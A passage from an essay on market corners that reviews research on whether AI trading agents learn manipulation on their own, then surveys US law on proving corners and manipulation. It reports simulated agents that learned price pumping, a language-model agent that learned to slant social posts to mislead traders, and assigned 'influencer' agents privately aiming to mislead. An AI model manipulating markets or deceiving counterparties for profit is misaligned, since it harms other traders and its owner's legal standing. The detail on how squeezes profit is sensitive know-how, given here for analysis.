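These obstacles would be smaller in some markets. In a cash-settled market, nobody has to take delivery, although somebody in the group still has to buy the good or token and lose money when its price falls. In a very small market, three or four accounts may be enough, which leaves fewer partners to defect. If positions are public, the others can see who defects. Hyperliquid had all three features in 2025, and four accounts made most of the known profit from the XPL squeeze. Those accounts could have belonged to one person, to partners or to strangers who noticed the same opportunity.

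Researchers could build a direct test from the worked example without much difficulty, by giving seven to sixteen learning agents a limit of 2.5 million contracts each and letting them choose how many units to accept and when to sell. The payoffs suggest that groups of seven would almost always fail, because a single defector turns everyone else's profit into a loss. Groups of twelve or more would have a better chance, especially if the agents could see each other's positions and the same shorts came back every month. If agents in the test regularly learned to share the deliveries without exchanging messages, limits on individual accounts would offer much less protection than they do now.

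## Do agents find manipulation without being told?

A programmer could instruct a trading agent to corner a market, but an agent rewarded for profit might also discover manipulation by itself. Researchers have looked for this in simulations since 2015, mostly with schemes simpler than a corner. In several experiments, the designers supplied more of the scheme than the agent did.

### Practice on fixed prices and on prices that react

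Developers usually test a trading program by backtesting, which means calculating what it would have earned at past prices. Those prices stay the same however much the program buys, so a program that practices this way can't learn that its own buying pushes prices up. *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?* (Mizuta, 2020) compares backtesting with a simulated market where prices respond to the program's orders.

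The market had 900 simulated investors, who traded one share at a time based on a fixed fair value, the recent price trend and random noise. After every ten orders, the program could buy one share, sell one or do nothing, making 800 decisions per run. A genetic algorithm, a search method that imitates natural selection, chose these decisions. It began with 10,000 random lists of 800 actions and tested each in the market. It kept the 400 most profitable lists and changed the others, mostly by splicing good lists together and altering some actions at random.

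After 1,500 rounds, or 15 million simulated runs, the best list had the program buy heavily near the start, which raised the price. Trend-following investors then kept buying, so the price went on rising with little help from the program, which later sold to them at a profit. When Mizuta repeated the search with prices that the program's orders could not affect, the best list mostly had it buy shares priced below their fair value.

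Nobody had told the program to manipulate the price, but this market made manipulation easy. Mizuta drew each investor's weight on past price movements from a range up to 100, and the weight on fair value from a range up to 1, so many investors chased trends hard. The investors also used the same random numbers in every run, so the search could memorize a list of trades for one market without learning how to respond to a new one. Mizuta ran the whole experiment only once, and argues that a single success proves that discovery is possible. That's right, but one success doesn't show how often it would happen.

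An agent trained on past prices could still end up cornering a market. Futures price histories contain real squeezes, such as the jump in propane in February 2004, and an agent could learn from them to hold long contracts into delivery whenever stocks are low. In a backtest, it would only profit from squeezes that other people caused. If its owner then gave it enough money, the same strategy could cause a squeeze, though nobody has tested this.

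### Losing on the trades to win on the benchmark

A manipulator can also make money by trading at a loss, if the trades move a benchmark on which a larger sum depends. In *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation*, Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman (2019) simulated a market with ten ordinary traders and one manipulator. The benchmark was the volume-weighted average price of all trades. The manipulator could hold at most 10 units of the security, but it had a stake outside the market equal to 40 units of the benchmark.

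This first manipulator followed a fixed rule: it priced its orders as an ordinary trader would, then shifted them up or down by a set amount to push the benchmark the way it needed. The researchers offered it shifts of between zero and 5,000, in a market where the security was worth 100,000 on average. They looked for an equilibrium, a combination of strategies from which no trader would gain by switching. In every market they examined, they found one in which the manipulator shifted its orders by 2,500.

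Simple arithmetic shows why overpaying can be worthwhile. Suppose 25 units trade in total. Overpaying by $1 on one of them raises the average price by 4 cents, which is worth $1.60 on a stake of 40 units. The manipulator breaks even with a stake of 25 units, and below that it loses money unless overpaying also pulls up the prices of other people's trades. As in a corner, the manipulator's stake has to be large compared with the market that sets the price.

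*Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) extends the 2019 version with strategies found by deep reinforcement learning, which stores the policy in a neural network. The reward was only the combined profit from the market and the benchmark. Manipulation lowered the manipulator's profit in the market and significantly raised its profit on the benchmark. In the 2019 version, the ordinary traders also gained, because the manipulator was in effect paying them to trade. Outsiders with contracts on the other side of the benchmark lost money.

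Of the published experiments on single agents, this one is the most relevant to corners, because it has the same structure as the cash-settled version of the worked example. It shows that a profit reward is enough to teach software to lose money on its trades in order to make more on its contracts. However, the researchers gave the manipulator its contracts at the start, so it never had to buy them from people who might have guessed its plan. A cornerer's costs and risks begin with those purchases.

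### Who chose to buy first?

Tsaknaki and colleagues tested whether a learning agent could find profitable round trips of the kind that Huberman and Stanzl's theorem rules out when permanent price impact is linear. In their market, an order for 15 units permanently moves the price only about 1.3 times as much as an order for one unit, whereas linear impact would move it 15 times as much. A trader can therefore raise the price with many small purchases and then sell in a few large orders, which lower it much less.

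Each episode had 21 steps, and the agent had to begin and end with no holdings. It could see only the time, its holdings and the current price. The researchers trained it for 500 episodes and tested it on 1,000 new ones. They compared it with a conventional approach that estimates price impact from practice orders and then calculates the best plan. That approach had an advantage because it started with the correct equations and only had to estimate the numbers in them.

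The table gives average profits in ten-thousandths of the model's unit of money, for three levels of random price movement.

| Random movement per step | Learning agent, 500 episodes | Model fitted to 500 orders | Model fitted to 5,000 orders | Plan computed from the true model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0168 | 11 | −5,942 | −4,082 | 48 |
| 0.0030 | 5 | −2,562 | 1 | 25 |
| 0.0020 | 5 | −1,071 | 13 | 23 |

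At the highest level, the agent's profit was statistically indistinguishable from luck. So was the profit of the plan computed from the true model, which suggests that an opportunity existed but 1,000 tests were too few to detect it. At the middle level, the agent made a small but significant profit and beat both fitted models. At the lowest level, its profit was again significant, but the model fitted to 5,000 orders did better. The agent beat the model fitted to 500 orders at every level. When random movements make estimates of price impact inaccurate, a plan based on those estimates can lose far more than a good plan earns.

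The researchers took the highest level of random movement from the price of Microsoft shares in April 2018. The other two levels are less than a fifth and about an eighth as large, so the agent made money reliably only in markets much calmer than the real one.

The reward formula also weakens the claim that the agent discovered manipulation. The agent learned to buy for 20 steps and sell everything at the last. But the formula adds the price of each unit the agent buys and subtracts a charge that grows with the square of the order. The order that scores best at any single step is the price divided by twice the charge's coefficient, which is always positive and therefore always a purchase. When the researchers reversed the sign, the agent learned to sell first. The reward therefore determined whether the agent bought or sold first, and the rule that it end with no holdings forced the final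 sale.

The agent did learn how large its orders should be, starting with large ones and shrinking them during training until the strategy made money after its own price impact. Tsaknaki and colleagues derive a formula for two-speed strategies, under which steady buying for 20 steps followed by a single sale can earn at most 0.0005. The agent averaged that amount at the two lower levels. Buying for 17 or 18 steps and spreading the sale over the rest would earn about twice as much, but the agent did not find this. It learned to carry out a manipulation well, but its designers had already determined most of the plan.

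### Spoofing and social media

In earlier work on spoofing, the software had even less to discover. Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015), in *Learning Unfair Trading*, used reinforcement learning to model spoofing and pinging, which means sending small orders to detect larger hidden ones. Tsaknaki and colleagues point out that the honest and manipulative actions had been defined in advance. The software learned when to manipulate, given trading costs, penalties and how easy it was to trade.

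An agent labelled a "manipulator" in a simulation may not manipulate anything. Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, trained an agent with that label on hourly prices for three crypto tokens. They rewarded it for trading often, as a rough stand-in for front-running and for wash trading, in which a trader buys from himself to create false activity. The agent's trades could not move prices. Its losses came in fewer but longer episodes than those of an agent rewarded for following trends, but this shows only the effect of rewarding frequent trading.

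Cartea (2023), in *Can Algorithms Learn to Manipulate the Order Book in Electronic Markets?*, asked which market conditions would lead a learning algorithm to spoof. The answer depends on a few quantities that anyone can estimate from market data, and conditions on Nasdaq favored spoofing. This is a model prediction based on real data, as no algorithm actually learned to spoof on Nasdaq.

Byrd found in 2022 that a learning program seeking only profit could discover spoofing on its own. Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, let a trading agent control a language model that posted to a social media feed read by other simulated traders. Without being told to mislead anyone, the agent learned to increase its profits by adjusting the tone of the posts.

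Spoofing and posting give quick feedback, since other traders react within moments and the software can link their reaction to what it did. A corner may take weeks to go from the first purchase to the first profit, and most of the actions in between cost money. Reinforcement learning is much worse at connecting a reward to actions that came long before it.

### Language models as traders

A language model hardly needs to discover manipulation, because its training text contains many descriptions of it, very likely including accounts of the Hunts and Salomon Brothers. The more important question is whether the model would manipulate a market when its owner had asked only for a good return.

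*Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) describes a simulated stock market in which language models play roles such as value investor, trend follower and market maker. The models followed their instructions even when this lost them money, and they pursued profit only if told to. Their conduct therefore depends heavily on a few lines of text from the owner. For one type of agent, the entire role description was "You are a speculator who tries to profit from market inefficiencies."

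In one scenario, Lopez-Lira set up two "influencer" agents to try to manipulate the price through messages. They traded with four followers, two value investors and one contrarian. The stock started at its true value of $28. The influencers posted that it looked cheap, the followers bought and repeated the message, and nobody listened to the contrarian's warning. The price reached $30.80, 10% above the stock's value, and the value investors sold. The influencers then posted that the stock looked expensive, which was true by then, and the price fell. Someone reading only that post would have had no reason to object to it, but the influencers wrote in their private notes that they wanted other agents to sell and drive the price down.

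*Your Agent Says Yes* (2026) describes a similar sequence in a market where agents with assigned roles launched an asset, promoted it and then sold their holdings. The paper's main safeguard did not cover the agents' messages to each other. In both experiments the researchers assigned the manipulative roles, so the results show that language models can carry out such a plan, but not that they would propose one. A simulation also cannot settle whether a model that accepts such a role in the simulation would refuse it with a real account.

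In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) gave agents based on 14 language models a more neutral instruction, to maximize their earnings. Most of their markets had 20 agents running on one model. Each agent began with 100 units of cash and four shares, and traded for 20 rounds. Cash earned 5% a round and each share paid an average dividend of 0.7, so a share was always worth 14. Before each round, the agents wrote down their plans and what they had learned.

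The agents still produced bubbles. They expected recent price rises to continue, and during bubbles their notes described chasing the trend. Prompts designed to counter particular habits made the bubbles smaller, and prompts that encouraged those habits made them larger. The agents also traded more consistently with their stated forecasts than human investors usually do. An agent's written reasoning could therefore be useful evidence of what it was trying to do, at least while the agent has no reason to disguise it.

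But these agents were riding bubbles together, and no single agent could manipulate the price much. At the start, an agent that spent all its cash at the fair price would have gone from holding four of the 80 shares to holding eleven. Ouyang and Sui also banned short selling and borrowing, so no agent owed shares it had to buy.

Like many people, the agents tended to sell assets that had risen and keep those that had fallen. This habit, which economists call the disposition effect, would get in the way of a corner. A cornerer has to hold a rising position until the shorts run out of alternatives, so an agent that sold its contracts as soon as they showed a profit would let the shorts close their positions early.

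### Freedom and money

There is less evidence from live prices. *AgenticAITA* (Letteri, 2026) ran a team of language-model agents on live market data for five days. The system handled 157 calls across 76 assets without human intervention, but it placed no real orders, so it could not move prices. The test shows that such a system can run unattended, but not whether it would manipulate a market.

*Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, a May 2026 study of crypto investment agents, reviewed tests of language models as traders and concluded that they were still unreliable when trading on their own. Developers of crypto agents agreed. One of the tests found that general intelligence did not translate into trading ability. Newer models may do better. In any case, cornering a market depends less on forecasting prices than on estimating supply and persuading others to sell.

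Large institutions have the money for a corner, but *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) predicts that most of them will use agents to combine signals, prepare orders and review trades, rather than to trade autonomously on a large scale. If that is right, the agents with the most freedom will mostly belong to retail customers, who have far less money. This protection against corners depends on business decisions, which a firm could reverse as soon as independent agents earned more than supervised ones.

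### What a learner would have to stumble on

None of these experiments includes delivery, a limited deliverable supply or a corner. Lopez-Lira's simulated market has some of the parts needed for a corner. In one scenario, three short sellers who owned no shares could borrow from a pool of 50,000, had to post 50% margin and faced forced purchases if the price rose too far. The other traders were two optimistic buyers, included to give the short sellers someone to sell to. No agent tried to buy up the shares and trap the short sellers, although it would be easy to add one with enough money to try.

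Suppose, as in the worked example, that an agent already holds 30 million contracts, bought at $10, and deliverable supply is 10 million units. If it accepted delivery of a random quantity between zero and 30 million units and sold its other contracts, it would make money about 60% of the time and earn almost $15 million on average. This rough example suggests that an agent would quickly learn to squeeze through even crude trial and error.

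With 20 million contracts, random choices would make money only about a third of the time and lose about $0.8 million on average, but the agent could still learn which quantities are profitable. Below about 17.3 million contracts, every delivery it accepts loses money. An agent that practices with small positions would therefore learn to avoid delivery and would have no evidence that accepting it is profitable with a larger position.

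Under these assumptions, an agent is more likely to learn to corner a market if its designers let it practice with positions much larger than the supply, or if it already holds such a position for some other reason. Limiting position size during training would then be a useful precaution. The calculation leaves out the cost of building the position, which could eliminate the profit, and assumes that the shorts never change their behavior.

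That last assumption is a weakness of many single-agent experiments. *Deep Learning to Trade* (2025) finds that when several agents learn at once, each distorts the returns that the others learn from, which reduces their profits. It warns against drawing conclusions about markets from studies of a single agent. The trend followers in Mizuta's market never learned to stop buying, but some in a real market probably would.

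The benchmark experiments are less vulnerable to this criticism. In the 2019 version, Shearer and colleagues let the ordinary traders choose their best response from five strategies, and in some settings the manipulation still paid. The manipulator only had to move a price on which its contracts depended, so no delivery was necessary. If an agent ever learns something like a corner without instructions, it is therefore more likely to do so in a thinly traded market with cash-settled contracts than in a market for a physical commodity such as copper.

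## What US law requires to prove a corner

If an AI agent cornered a market, US authorities would rely on statutes that Congress wrote for human traders. The main statute for futures, the Commodity Exchange Act of 1936, bans corners and manipulation without defining either term. One federal court suggested that Congress left manipulation undefined because it feared clever traders would get around any list of forbidden acts. Judges and officials have therefore worked out the meaning case by case, mostly in disputes about farm goods and energy. The outcome often depends on how the trader wanted the price to move.

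### Five overlapping rules

Section 9(a)(2) of the Act makes it a felony to manipulate the price of a commodity or "to corner or attempt to corner any such commodity". The maximum punishment is ten years in prison and a $1 million fine, according to the U.S. Code's *Violations generally; punishment; costs of prosecution*.

Section 6(c)(3) bans manipulation and lets the CFTC bring civil cases against it. Rule 180.2, published in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Prohibition on price manipulation* (2021), repeats the ban almost word for word. Neither mentions corners, but the CFTC and the courts treat a deliberate corner as a kind of manipulation. When Congress rewrote the statute's manipulation provisions in 2010, it set the maximum civil penalty at the greater of $1 million or three times the trader's gain, as the CFTC noted in its 2011 rules.

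CFTC Rule 180.1, which took effect in August 2011, covers deception and prohibits intentionally or recklessly using a manipulative device or scheme to defraud. Recklessness means an extreme departure from ordinary care that creates a danger of misleading other traders, where the trader knew of the danger or it was too obvious to miss. A trader can therefore break this rule without intending to move the price.

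Company shares come under a different law, the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which confusingly has its own section 9(a)(2).

| Provision | What it bans | State of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Commodity Exchange Act, section 9(a)(2) | Manipulating a price, cornering a commodity, or attempting either | Specific intent, meaning the purpose of causing an artificial price |
| Commodity Exchange Act, section 6(c)(3), and Rule 180.2 | Manipulating a price, or attempting to | Specific intent |
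| Commodity Exchange Act, section 6(c)(1), and Rule 180.1 | Fraud, including manipulation by deception | Intent or recklessness |
| Securities Exchange Act, section 9(a)(2) | A series of trades that moves a security's price or creates active trading | The purpose of inducing others to buy or sell |
| Securities Exchange Act, section 10(b), and Rule 10b-5 | Fraud, including manipulation by deception | Intent; most courts also accept recklessness |

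Courts disagree about whether real share trades can be illegal because of their purpose alone. In 2001 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held in *Markowski v. SEC* that they can. The same year, one in Philadelphia held in *GFL Advantage Fund v. Colkitt* that there must also be some deception beyond the trading itself. A share corner built on real purchases and no lies might therefore be lawful in one part of the country and not in another.

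### Ability to move the price

For commodities, the CFTC and the courts use a four-part test under section 9(a)(2), section 6(c)(3) and Rule 180.2. The trader must have been able to influence the price, the price must have been artificial, and the trader must have caused the artificial price and specifically intended to do so. An attempt requires only that intent and some act that furthered it, according to *CEA Manipulation Law Webinar* (2019) from FIA, the futures industry's trade association. A failed corner can be easier to prove than a successful one, because nobody has to show what the price would otherwise have been.

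The ability to influence the price depends on how much of the good the shorts could have found elsewhere. On 15 October 1957, the last day of trading in that month's cotton futures in New York and New Orleans, shorts still owed 13,400 bales. The cotton merchant Volkart Brothers was long 12,100 of them, and other longs held contracts for the remaining 1,300. People other than Volkart owned only about 5,000 bales that inspectors had certified for delivery. Even if the shorts had bought all of those bales and all of the other longs' contracts, they would have had to cover about 7,100 more by buying back contracts from Volkart or finding cotton that was already going through certification.

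The Department of Agriculture, which policed futures markets at the time, ordered a 15-day trading ban for Volkart and two of its executives. The appeals court opinion by Rives (1962), *Volkart Brothers, Inc. v. Freeman*, overturned the order. Warehouses at the delivery ports held about 1.25 million bales that nobody had submitted for certification. The Department considered these bales irrelevant, because a short who owned no cotton on the last day had no time to buy some and get it certified. Rives counted them as available supply, because the shorts could have started earlier. Merchants who did so supplied almost a quarter of the cotton delivered under the contracts.

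This way of counting supply makes a corner very hard to prove, because nearly any good will look plentiful if the count includes everything the shorts might have obtained with enough planning. But whether a corner works depends on what they can obtain near expiry at a normal cost.

Nine years later, in *Cargill, Incorporated v. Hardin* (1971), another appeals court upheld a finding that the grain company Cargill had manipulated the price of May 1963 wheat futures. Cargill had a dominant long position and also held nearly all the wheat that shorts could deliver. But the Department had suspended the sanctions because the case had dragged on, through no fault of Cargill's, and because the company had apparently relied on the Volkart ruling.

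Courts also disagree on whether contracts alone can make a corner. In *United States v. Radley*, the criminal case against BP's propane traders, Miller (2009), a federal trial judge in Texas, held that a corner requires control of the physical supply as well as a dominant long position. He reasoned that having the right to receive propane at the end of the month doesn't mean controlling it now. The CFTC's civil complaint had alleged that BP owned nearly half the propane in the network at the start of February, but Miller found no such allegation in the indictment, and prosecutors didn't dispute its absence. They relied on older case law under which buying contracts for more than the known supply could be enough.

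The wider offense of manipulation doesn't require a trader to control the supply. Blakey (2015), in *US Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Kraft Foods Group, Inc*, held that a dominant position can be enough even without a corner or squeeze. The CFTC accused Kraft of holding 87% of the open interest in a wheat contract and more than five times the exchange's position limit. Blakey was deciding only whether the case could go ahead, so he took the CFTC's allegations as true.

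### Artificial prices

An artificial price is one that does not reflect legitimate supply and demand. The CFTC gave the standard account in a 1982 case against the Indiana Farm Bureau Cooperative, which had held a large long position in July 1973 corn futures when their price jumped at expiry. Under that account, a price is artificial if a factor that isn't a legitimate part of the commodity's pricing affected it.

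This definition is hard to apply because it depends on what counts as "legitimate". A false report of a shortage is clearly illegitimate, but a cornerer distorts the price with real purchases and a real refusal to sell. If those purchases are illegitimate only because of their purpose, proving an artificial price amounts to proving intent a second time.

Judges have suggested several solutions. One court said that a price may be artificial if it is higher than it would have been without the defendant's conduct. By that test, the price the shorts paid in the worked example would be artificial by $4.75 a unit. But any large purchase raises the price somewhat, so the test would catch many innocent buyers unless the authorities also had to prove intent.

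A 1971 Agriculture Department decision, *In re Henner*, used a narrower standard, under which a price is artificial if a buyer deliberately pays more than he has to in order to raise the quoted price. The CFTC's case against Anthony DiPlacido, an electricity futures trader, involved similar conduct. In 1998, he sold below the best available bids or bought above the best available offers near the close, when the exchange set the day's settlement price. These were real trades, and the scheme didn't require him to lie to anyone. He was trading for Avista Energy, which held much larger options contracts that paid out according to that price. The CFTC found that he had manipulated the price on four occasions over four months, and fined him $1 million in 2008.

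Miller took a much narrower view the following year. BP's traders had repeatedly posted the highest bid, placed several bids at once, and refused to sell. According to Miller, none of this was clearly outside legitimate supply and demand, because the bids were real and the traders honored them when someone accepted. He wrote that without a false statement, a large company's demand is part of total demand. He therefore found the ban on manipulation too vague to support criminal charges on these facts. By this reasoning, the $14.75 in the worked example might count as a genuine price.

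The defendants in CFTC v. Wilson, decided in 2018, were Don Wilson and his firm DRW, who openly wanted to raise the price of an interest-rate futures contract they believed was too cheap. During the minutes when the exchange calculated the settlement price, they placed bids above the price it would otherwise have used. Hardly anyone traded the contract, and the bids raised its price. After a trial, Judge Richard Sullivan ruled that the CFTC had not proved that the resulting price was artificial. DRW had bid what it was willing to pay, and the new price was arguably closer to the contract's true value than the old one.

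Goelman's conclusion is the title of his article, *Decision in DRW Makes It Even Harder For The CFTC To Prove Up Manipulation*. But a cornerer would find it hard to use Wilson's defense, because she doesn't believe that the goods are worth $14.75. Her plan assumes that she will resell them for $9.50. In court, she would have trouble explaining why she took delivery of 19.5 million units knowing that she would resell them at a loss.

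### Causation and intent

Prices rarely rise for only one reason. In 1987 the CFTC dismissed a case against traders named Cox and Frey over May 1971 wheat futures, reasoning that manipulation charges fail if nobody can separate a defendant's effect from the other causes of an artificial price. Those other causes might include a bad harvest, a late barge or the shorts' own delay. The defendant's effect may be easier to separate in a small market, because the cornerer's trades are so large compared with everyone else's. In the Kraft case, Judge Blakey accepted the company's emails and the price changes around its trades as enough evidence of causation to let the claim proceed.

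The remaining element, specific intent, has decided more of the reported corner and squeeze cases than any other. In the Indiana Farm Bureau decision, the CFTC required proof that a trader acted with the "purpose or conscious object" of causing a price that did not reflect legitimate supply and demand, and it dismissed the charges. Knowing that one's trades will probably raise the price is not enough, because that standard would make every large buyer a manipulator.

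In a 2010 case, investors accused the pipeline company Energy Transfer Partners of pushing down the price of natural gas at the Houston Ship Channel, which they said would foreseeably lower prices at Henry Hub in Louisiana, where their futures contracts called for delivery. The law firm Jones Day's account, *Fifth Circuit Adopts "Specific Intent" Standard to Dismiss Natural Gas Market Manipulation* (2010), explains that the appeals court upheld the dismissal of their claims. The investors had to show that the company intended to manipulate the price of the gas underlying their contracts, not just that lower futures prices were a foreseeable result of what it did in Houston.

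Traders seldom confess, so courts infer intent from their words and actions. Recorded phone calls helped the CFTC against DiPlacido. In the Kraft case, the CFTC pointed to emails in which a procurement director predicted how the market would react to the company's purchases. It also pointed out that Kraft bought futures for about 15 million bushels of wheat, a six-month supply, when its mill had room for less than one million more. Judge Blakey thought a purchase that made so little business sense could support an inference of improper purpose.

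### Refusing to sell cheaply

Suppose the coffee trader in the toy market had bought her 300 contracts and put 1,500 tonnes in the warehouses to supply a chain of cafés. A dock strike then leaves the shorts unable to get coffee from anyone else. If she notices and asks for three times the normal price to release them from their contracts, she has probably done nothing illegal under the Volkart decision.

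Rives reasoned that a futures contract obliges a short to deliver, so a short who has made no preparations has taken that risk on himself. If the longs had to rescue such shorts at a reasonable price, nobody would need to prepare, and the futures exchange would become what Rives called a gambling institution. He also doubted that Congress could constitutionally punish people for charging what others might consider an unreasonable price, since traders could not know in advance where the limit lay. The alleged overcharge in Volkart's case was only $21,230. The firm sold its contracts for $1,833,040, about 1.2% more than they would have brought at the previous day's prices.

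Miller made the same point in general terms, writing that "a party is never required to sell or purchase anything" unless a contract or a position limit compels it. Likewise, a homeowner who won't sell to a developer except at an enormous price has not manipulated the housing market.

Rives required proof that Volkart had planned the squeeze as well as profited from it. He also quoted a court's view, from a 1953 case about egg futures, that a trader who corners a market unintentionally should not lose the right to trade. So if the coffee trader had bought the 1,500 tonnes to keep them from the shorts, demanding the same price could be a crime.

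A trader who does not plan a shortage but squeezes the shorts if one occurs, like the speculator in Pirrong's 2007 model, falls in between. He neither causes the shortage nor knows that it is coming, so on Rives's reasoning he would probably escape liability, even though he collects as much from the shorts as a trader who planned the squeeze for months. A prosecutor would do better to focus on what he did after the shortage became clear, such as accepting goods he had no use for to raise the price of his remaining contracts.

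### What happened to the cornerers

Minpeco, a Peruvian state company that sold minerals, was short silver when the price soared, and it sued the Hunts. Its claims included manipulation and conspiracy under antitrust law. In 1988 a jury awarded it damages that came to more than $130 million after the court tripled part of them, as antitrust law allows. The conspiracy claim was possible because the Hunts had worked with several partners, so it would not apply to a single trader with a single account. The CFTC brought its own case and settled it in 1989, when Bunker Hunt accepted a $10 million fine and a ban on trading commodities.

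In October 2007, BP paid about $303 million, and a grand jury charged four of its employees, including vice president James Summers, with conspiring to corner the propane market in the US Department of Justice case *United States of America v. Mark David Radley*. A second indictment followed in 2009, and Judge Miller dismissed all 26 of its counts.

His main ground was an exemption that applied whether or not there had been a corner. In 2000 Congress had exempted private deals in non-farm commodities from the Commodity Exchange Act if the parties were large enough to qualify, negotiated individually and traded away from an organized exchange. Traders bought this propane directly from each other, through brokers or on an electronic bulletin board called Chalkboard, and the exemption covered all three. Prosecutors argued that misleading bids and false denials, such as one trader's claim that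 BP would be consuming the propane, weren't really transactions. The appeals court disagreed. In *United States of America v. Mark David Radley*, Chief Judge Jones (2011) explained that anyone could have accepted the bids and that negotiating is part of doing a deal.

The exemption ended in July 2011, so traders could not use it today. The appeals court declined to say whether the ban on manipulation was too vague, and it didn't need to decide whether a corner requires physical control. Miller's opinions on both points are those of one trial judge. A defense lawyer would cite them, but other courts are free to disagree.

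BP paid heavily to settle, but the employees prosecuted for making the trade were not convicted. Settlements like those of BP, Sumitomo and Merrill Lynch punish cornerers and those who help them, but they do not change what the law means.

### Market power without a lie

Rule 180.1 might have given the CFTC an easier way to pursue cornerers, because it requires only recklessness, which is easier to prove than purpose. The Kraft case was the first to test whether the rule covers abuse of market power without deception.

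According to the CFTC, Kraft wanted cheaper wheat for its flour mill in Toledo, Ohio, in the autumn of 2011. It bought wheat futures worth about $90 million to make sellers believe that it would take delivery instead of buying from them. Cash wheat in Toledo fell from $6.16 to $5.86 a bushel, while the futures rose from $5.75 to $6.12. Kraft sold most of its position and shipped 660,000 bushels, less than 5% of the wheat its contracts covered. The CFTC put Kraft's profit at more than $5.4 million. This was not a corner, because Kraft was not trying to trap the shorts.

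The rule bans "any manipulative device, scheme, or artifice to defraud". The CFTC read this as separate bans on manipulation and fraud, and argued that Kraft had broken the first by abusing its market power (Westlaw Journal, 2016). Blakey disagreed. He pointed out that if "to defraud" applied only to "artifice", the rule would also ban any trading "scheme", including a plan to buy low and sell high. Congress had also copied the wording from section 10(b) of the securities law, and the Supreme Court had long held that section 10(b) covers only fraud.

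Blakey still let the claim go ahead, because he thought a large position could itself deceive. Kraft had allegedly sent the market a false signal of demand by buying wheat futures that it did not intend to use. On this reading of Rule 180.1, a trader who pretends that she will take delivery may have committed fraud, but the rule is harder to apply to one who corners a market by taking delivery of every unit as she intended, because her signal of demand was true.

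However, most corners soon involve deception. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibition on the employment, or attempted employment, of manipulative and deceptive devices*, traders generally do not have to reveal information about their positions, but if they speak, they must not leave a misleading impression. Hamanaka's story that he was seeking high-grade copper for customers would be risky today, and so would the BP trader's remark about consuming the propane. The CFTC would have little to use under this rule against a cornerer who says nothing and has no partners to mislead.

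The Kraft litigation never resolved whether using market power short of a corner or squeeze is manipulation. Bracewell's *Long-Awaited CFTC v. Kraft Settlement Resolves Manipulation Allegations* notes that the case had raised this question and that many observers had hoped for a clearer answer. Blakey approved a $16 million settlement, then canceled it in October 2019 after a higher court's ruling undermined its confidentiality terms, as A&O Shearman's *CFTC Settlement In Kraft Unwound Due To Ineffectuality Of Confidentiality Provisions* (2019) reports. Baking Business' *Judge orders payment in wheat manipulation case* covers his final order in May 2022, which was for the same amount, almost exactly three times the alleged profit. Kraft didn't admit the allegations, and nobody proved them.

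Waldman (2022), in *Tracking the Expansion of CFTC's Manipulation Rule*, calls the rule a catch-all against fraud. The CFTC has also applied it to insider trading, theft of customers' money, spoofing and foreign bribery, and to fraud in buying and selling digital assets, where there may be no futures contract.

### A thin record at trial

In 2010 CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton said the agency had successfully prosecuted only one manipulation case in its 35 years. That case, against DiPlacido, went before an administrative judge and the commission itself rather than a jury. The CFTC lost the Wilson trial, which Mondaq's *Screaming Into a Pit* describes as the agency's first manipulation trial in years.

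The CFTC's case against Eric Moncada is a doubtful example of a win at trial. The CFTC accused him of trying to manipulate wheat futures, and he had to pay $1.56 million and stay out of wheat futures for five years. FindKnowDo's *Federal Court Fines Individual for Attempting to Manipulate the Wheat Futures Market* points out that the older intent standard applied and that the judge had ordered a trial on intent, but the documents don't show whether he ever decided that issue.

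The law has an effect even though the authorities have won few trials. BP, Sumitomo and Kraft all paid large sums without losing a trial, presumably because they thought they might lose. But the small number of wins means that defendants who are willing to fight have a reasonable chance, and that the authorities have had few opportunities to establish what the four-part test requires in a modern corner case.

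The most important recent ruling involved Mango Markets, a crypto exchange. In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg used two accounts there to bet both for and against the exchange's own token, bought the token to drive up its price, and borrowed about $110 million against the gain. A New York jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud in 2024. In May 2025, the judge overturned all three verdicts because prosecutors had brought the two commodities charges in the wrong district and, on wire fraud, had not shown that he made any false statement to the exchange, which lent money automatically. The ruling didn't decide whether he had manipulated the price, but it shows that a charge based on lies may achieve little when the other party is a program that acts automatically without requiring any statements, like the vault in the JELLY squeeze.

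### Should honest trades be illegal at all?

Daniel Fischel and David Ross argued in *Should the Law Prohibit "Manipulation" in Financial Markets?* (1991) that the law should drop the idea of manipulation altogether. They would ban fictitious trades, in which a trader deals with himself, as a kind of fraud, and they would allow genuine trades whatever the trader intends.

They first argue that manipulation is hard to define, because no outside observer can tell a manipulative purchase from an ordinary one, so the law must rely on what the trader was thinking. They then argue that manipulation by trading largely deters itself, because buying heavily and selling again usually loses money. In their view, a ban therefore prevents little harm but frightens off honest traders, who worry that somebody will later read a bad motive into a large order. Frank Easterbrook made a related argument in 1986,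 that exchanges have their own reasons to stop manipulation because customers will leave a market prone to it.

The definitional point is strong, and the confusion over artificial prices supports it. The claim that manipulation deters itself is much weaker. Steve Thel, a law professor, replied in 1994 that traders can lose money on the trades that move a price and still profit if a larger contract depends on that price. DiPlacido's electricity trades worked this way.

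Corners are an even clearer exception, because a cornerer sells to shorts who have to buy. The shorts also lose far more than she gains, so the harm that a ban could prevent is not small. Easterbrook's argument is not much stronger. Pirrong (1995) found that commodity exchanges did very little to stop manipulation in the years before federal law banned it. An exchange's members may include the people who profit from corners, and most of the harm falls on outsiders.

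Fischel and Ross could still reply that a ban that depends on working out a trader's intent is a bad way to deal with a real problem. Pirrong answers that corners leave evidence that doesn't depend on intent. In his study of Ferruzzi's soybean position in 1989, he looked at whether the price for July delivery had risen relative to prices for later months and other locations, and whether it fell back when the squeeze ended. He also looked at the flow of beans, because an ordinary shortage also raises the price for immediate delivery but gives nobody a reason to ship beans into Chicago and straight back out.

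## Whose intent counts when the agent decides

When the CFTC sued DiPlacido and Kraft, it had phone calls and emails in which people discussed how their trades would affect the price. The owner of an AI agent may never have thought about the price. If he asked only for a good return and the agent cornered a market to earn it, the authorities would have to prove somebody's specific intent without that kind of evidence, or find a charge that doesn't require specific intent.

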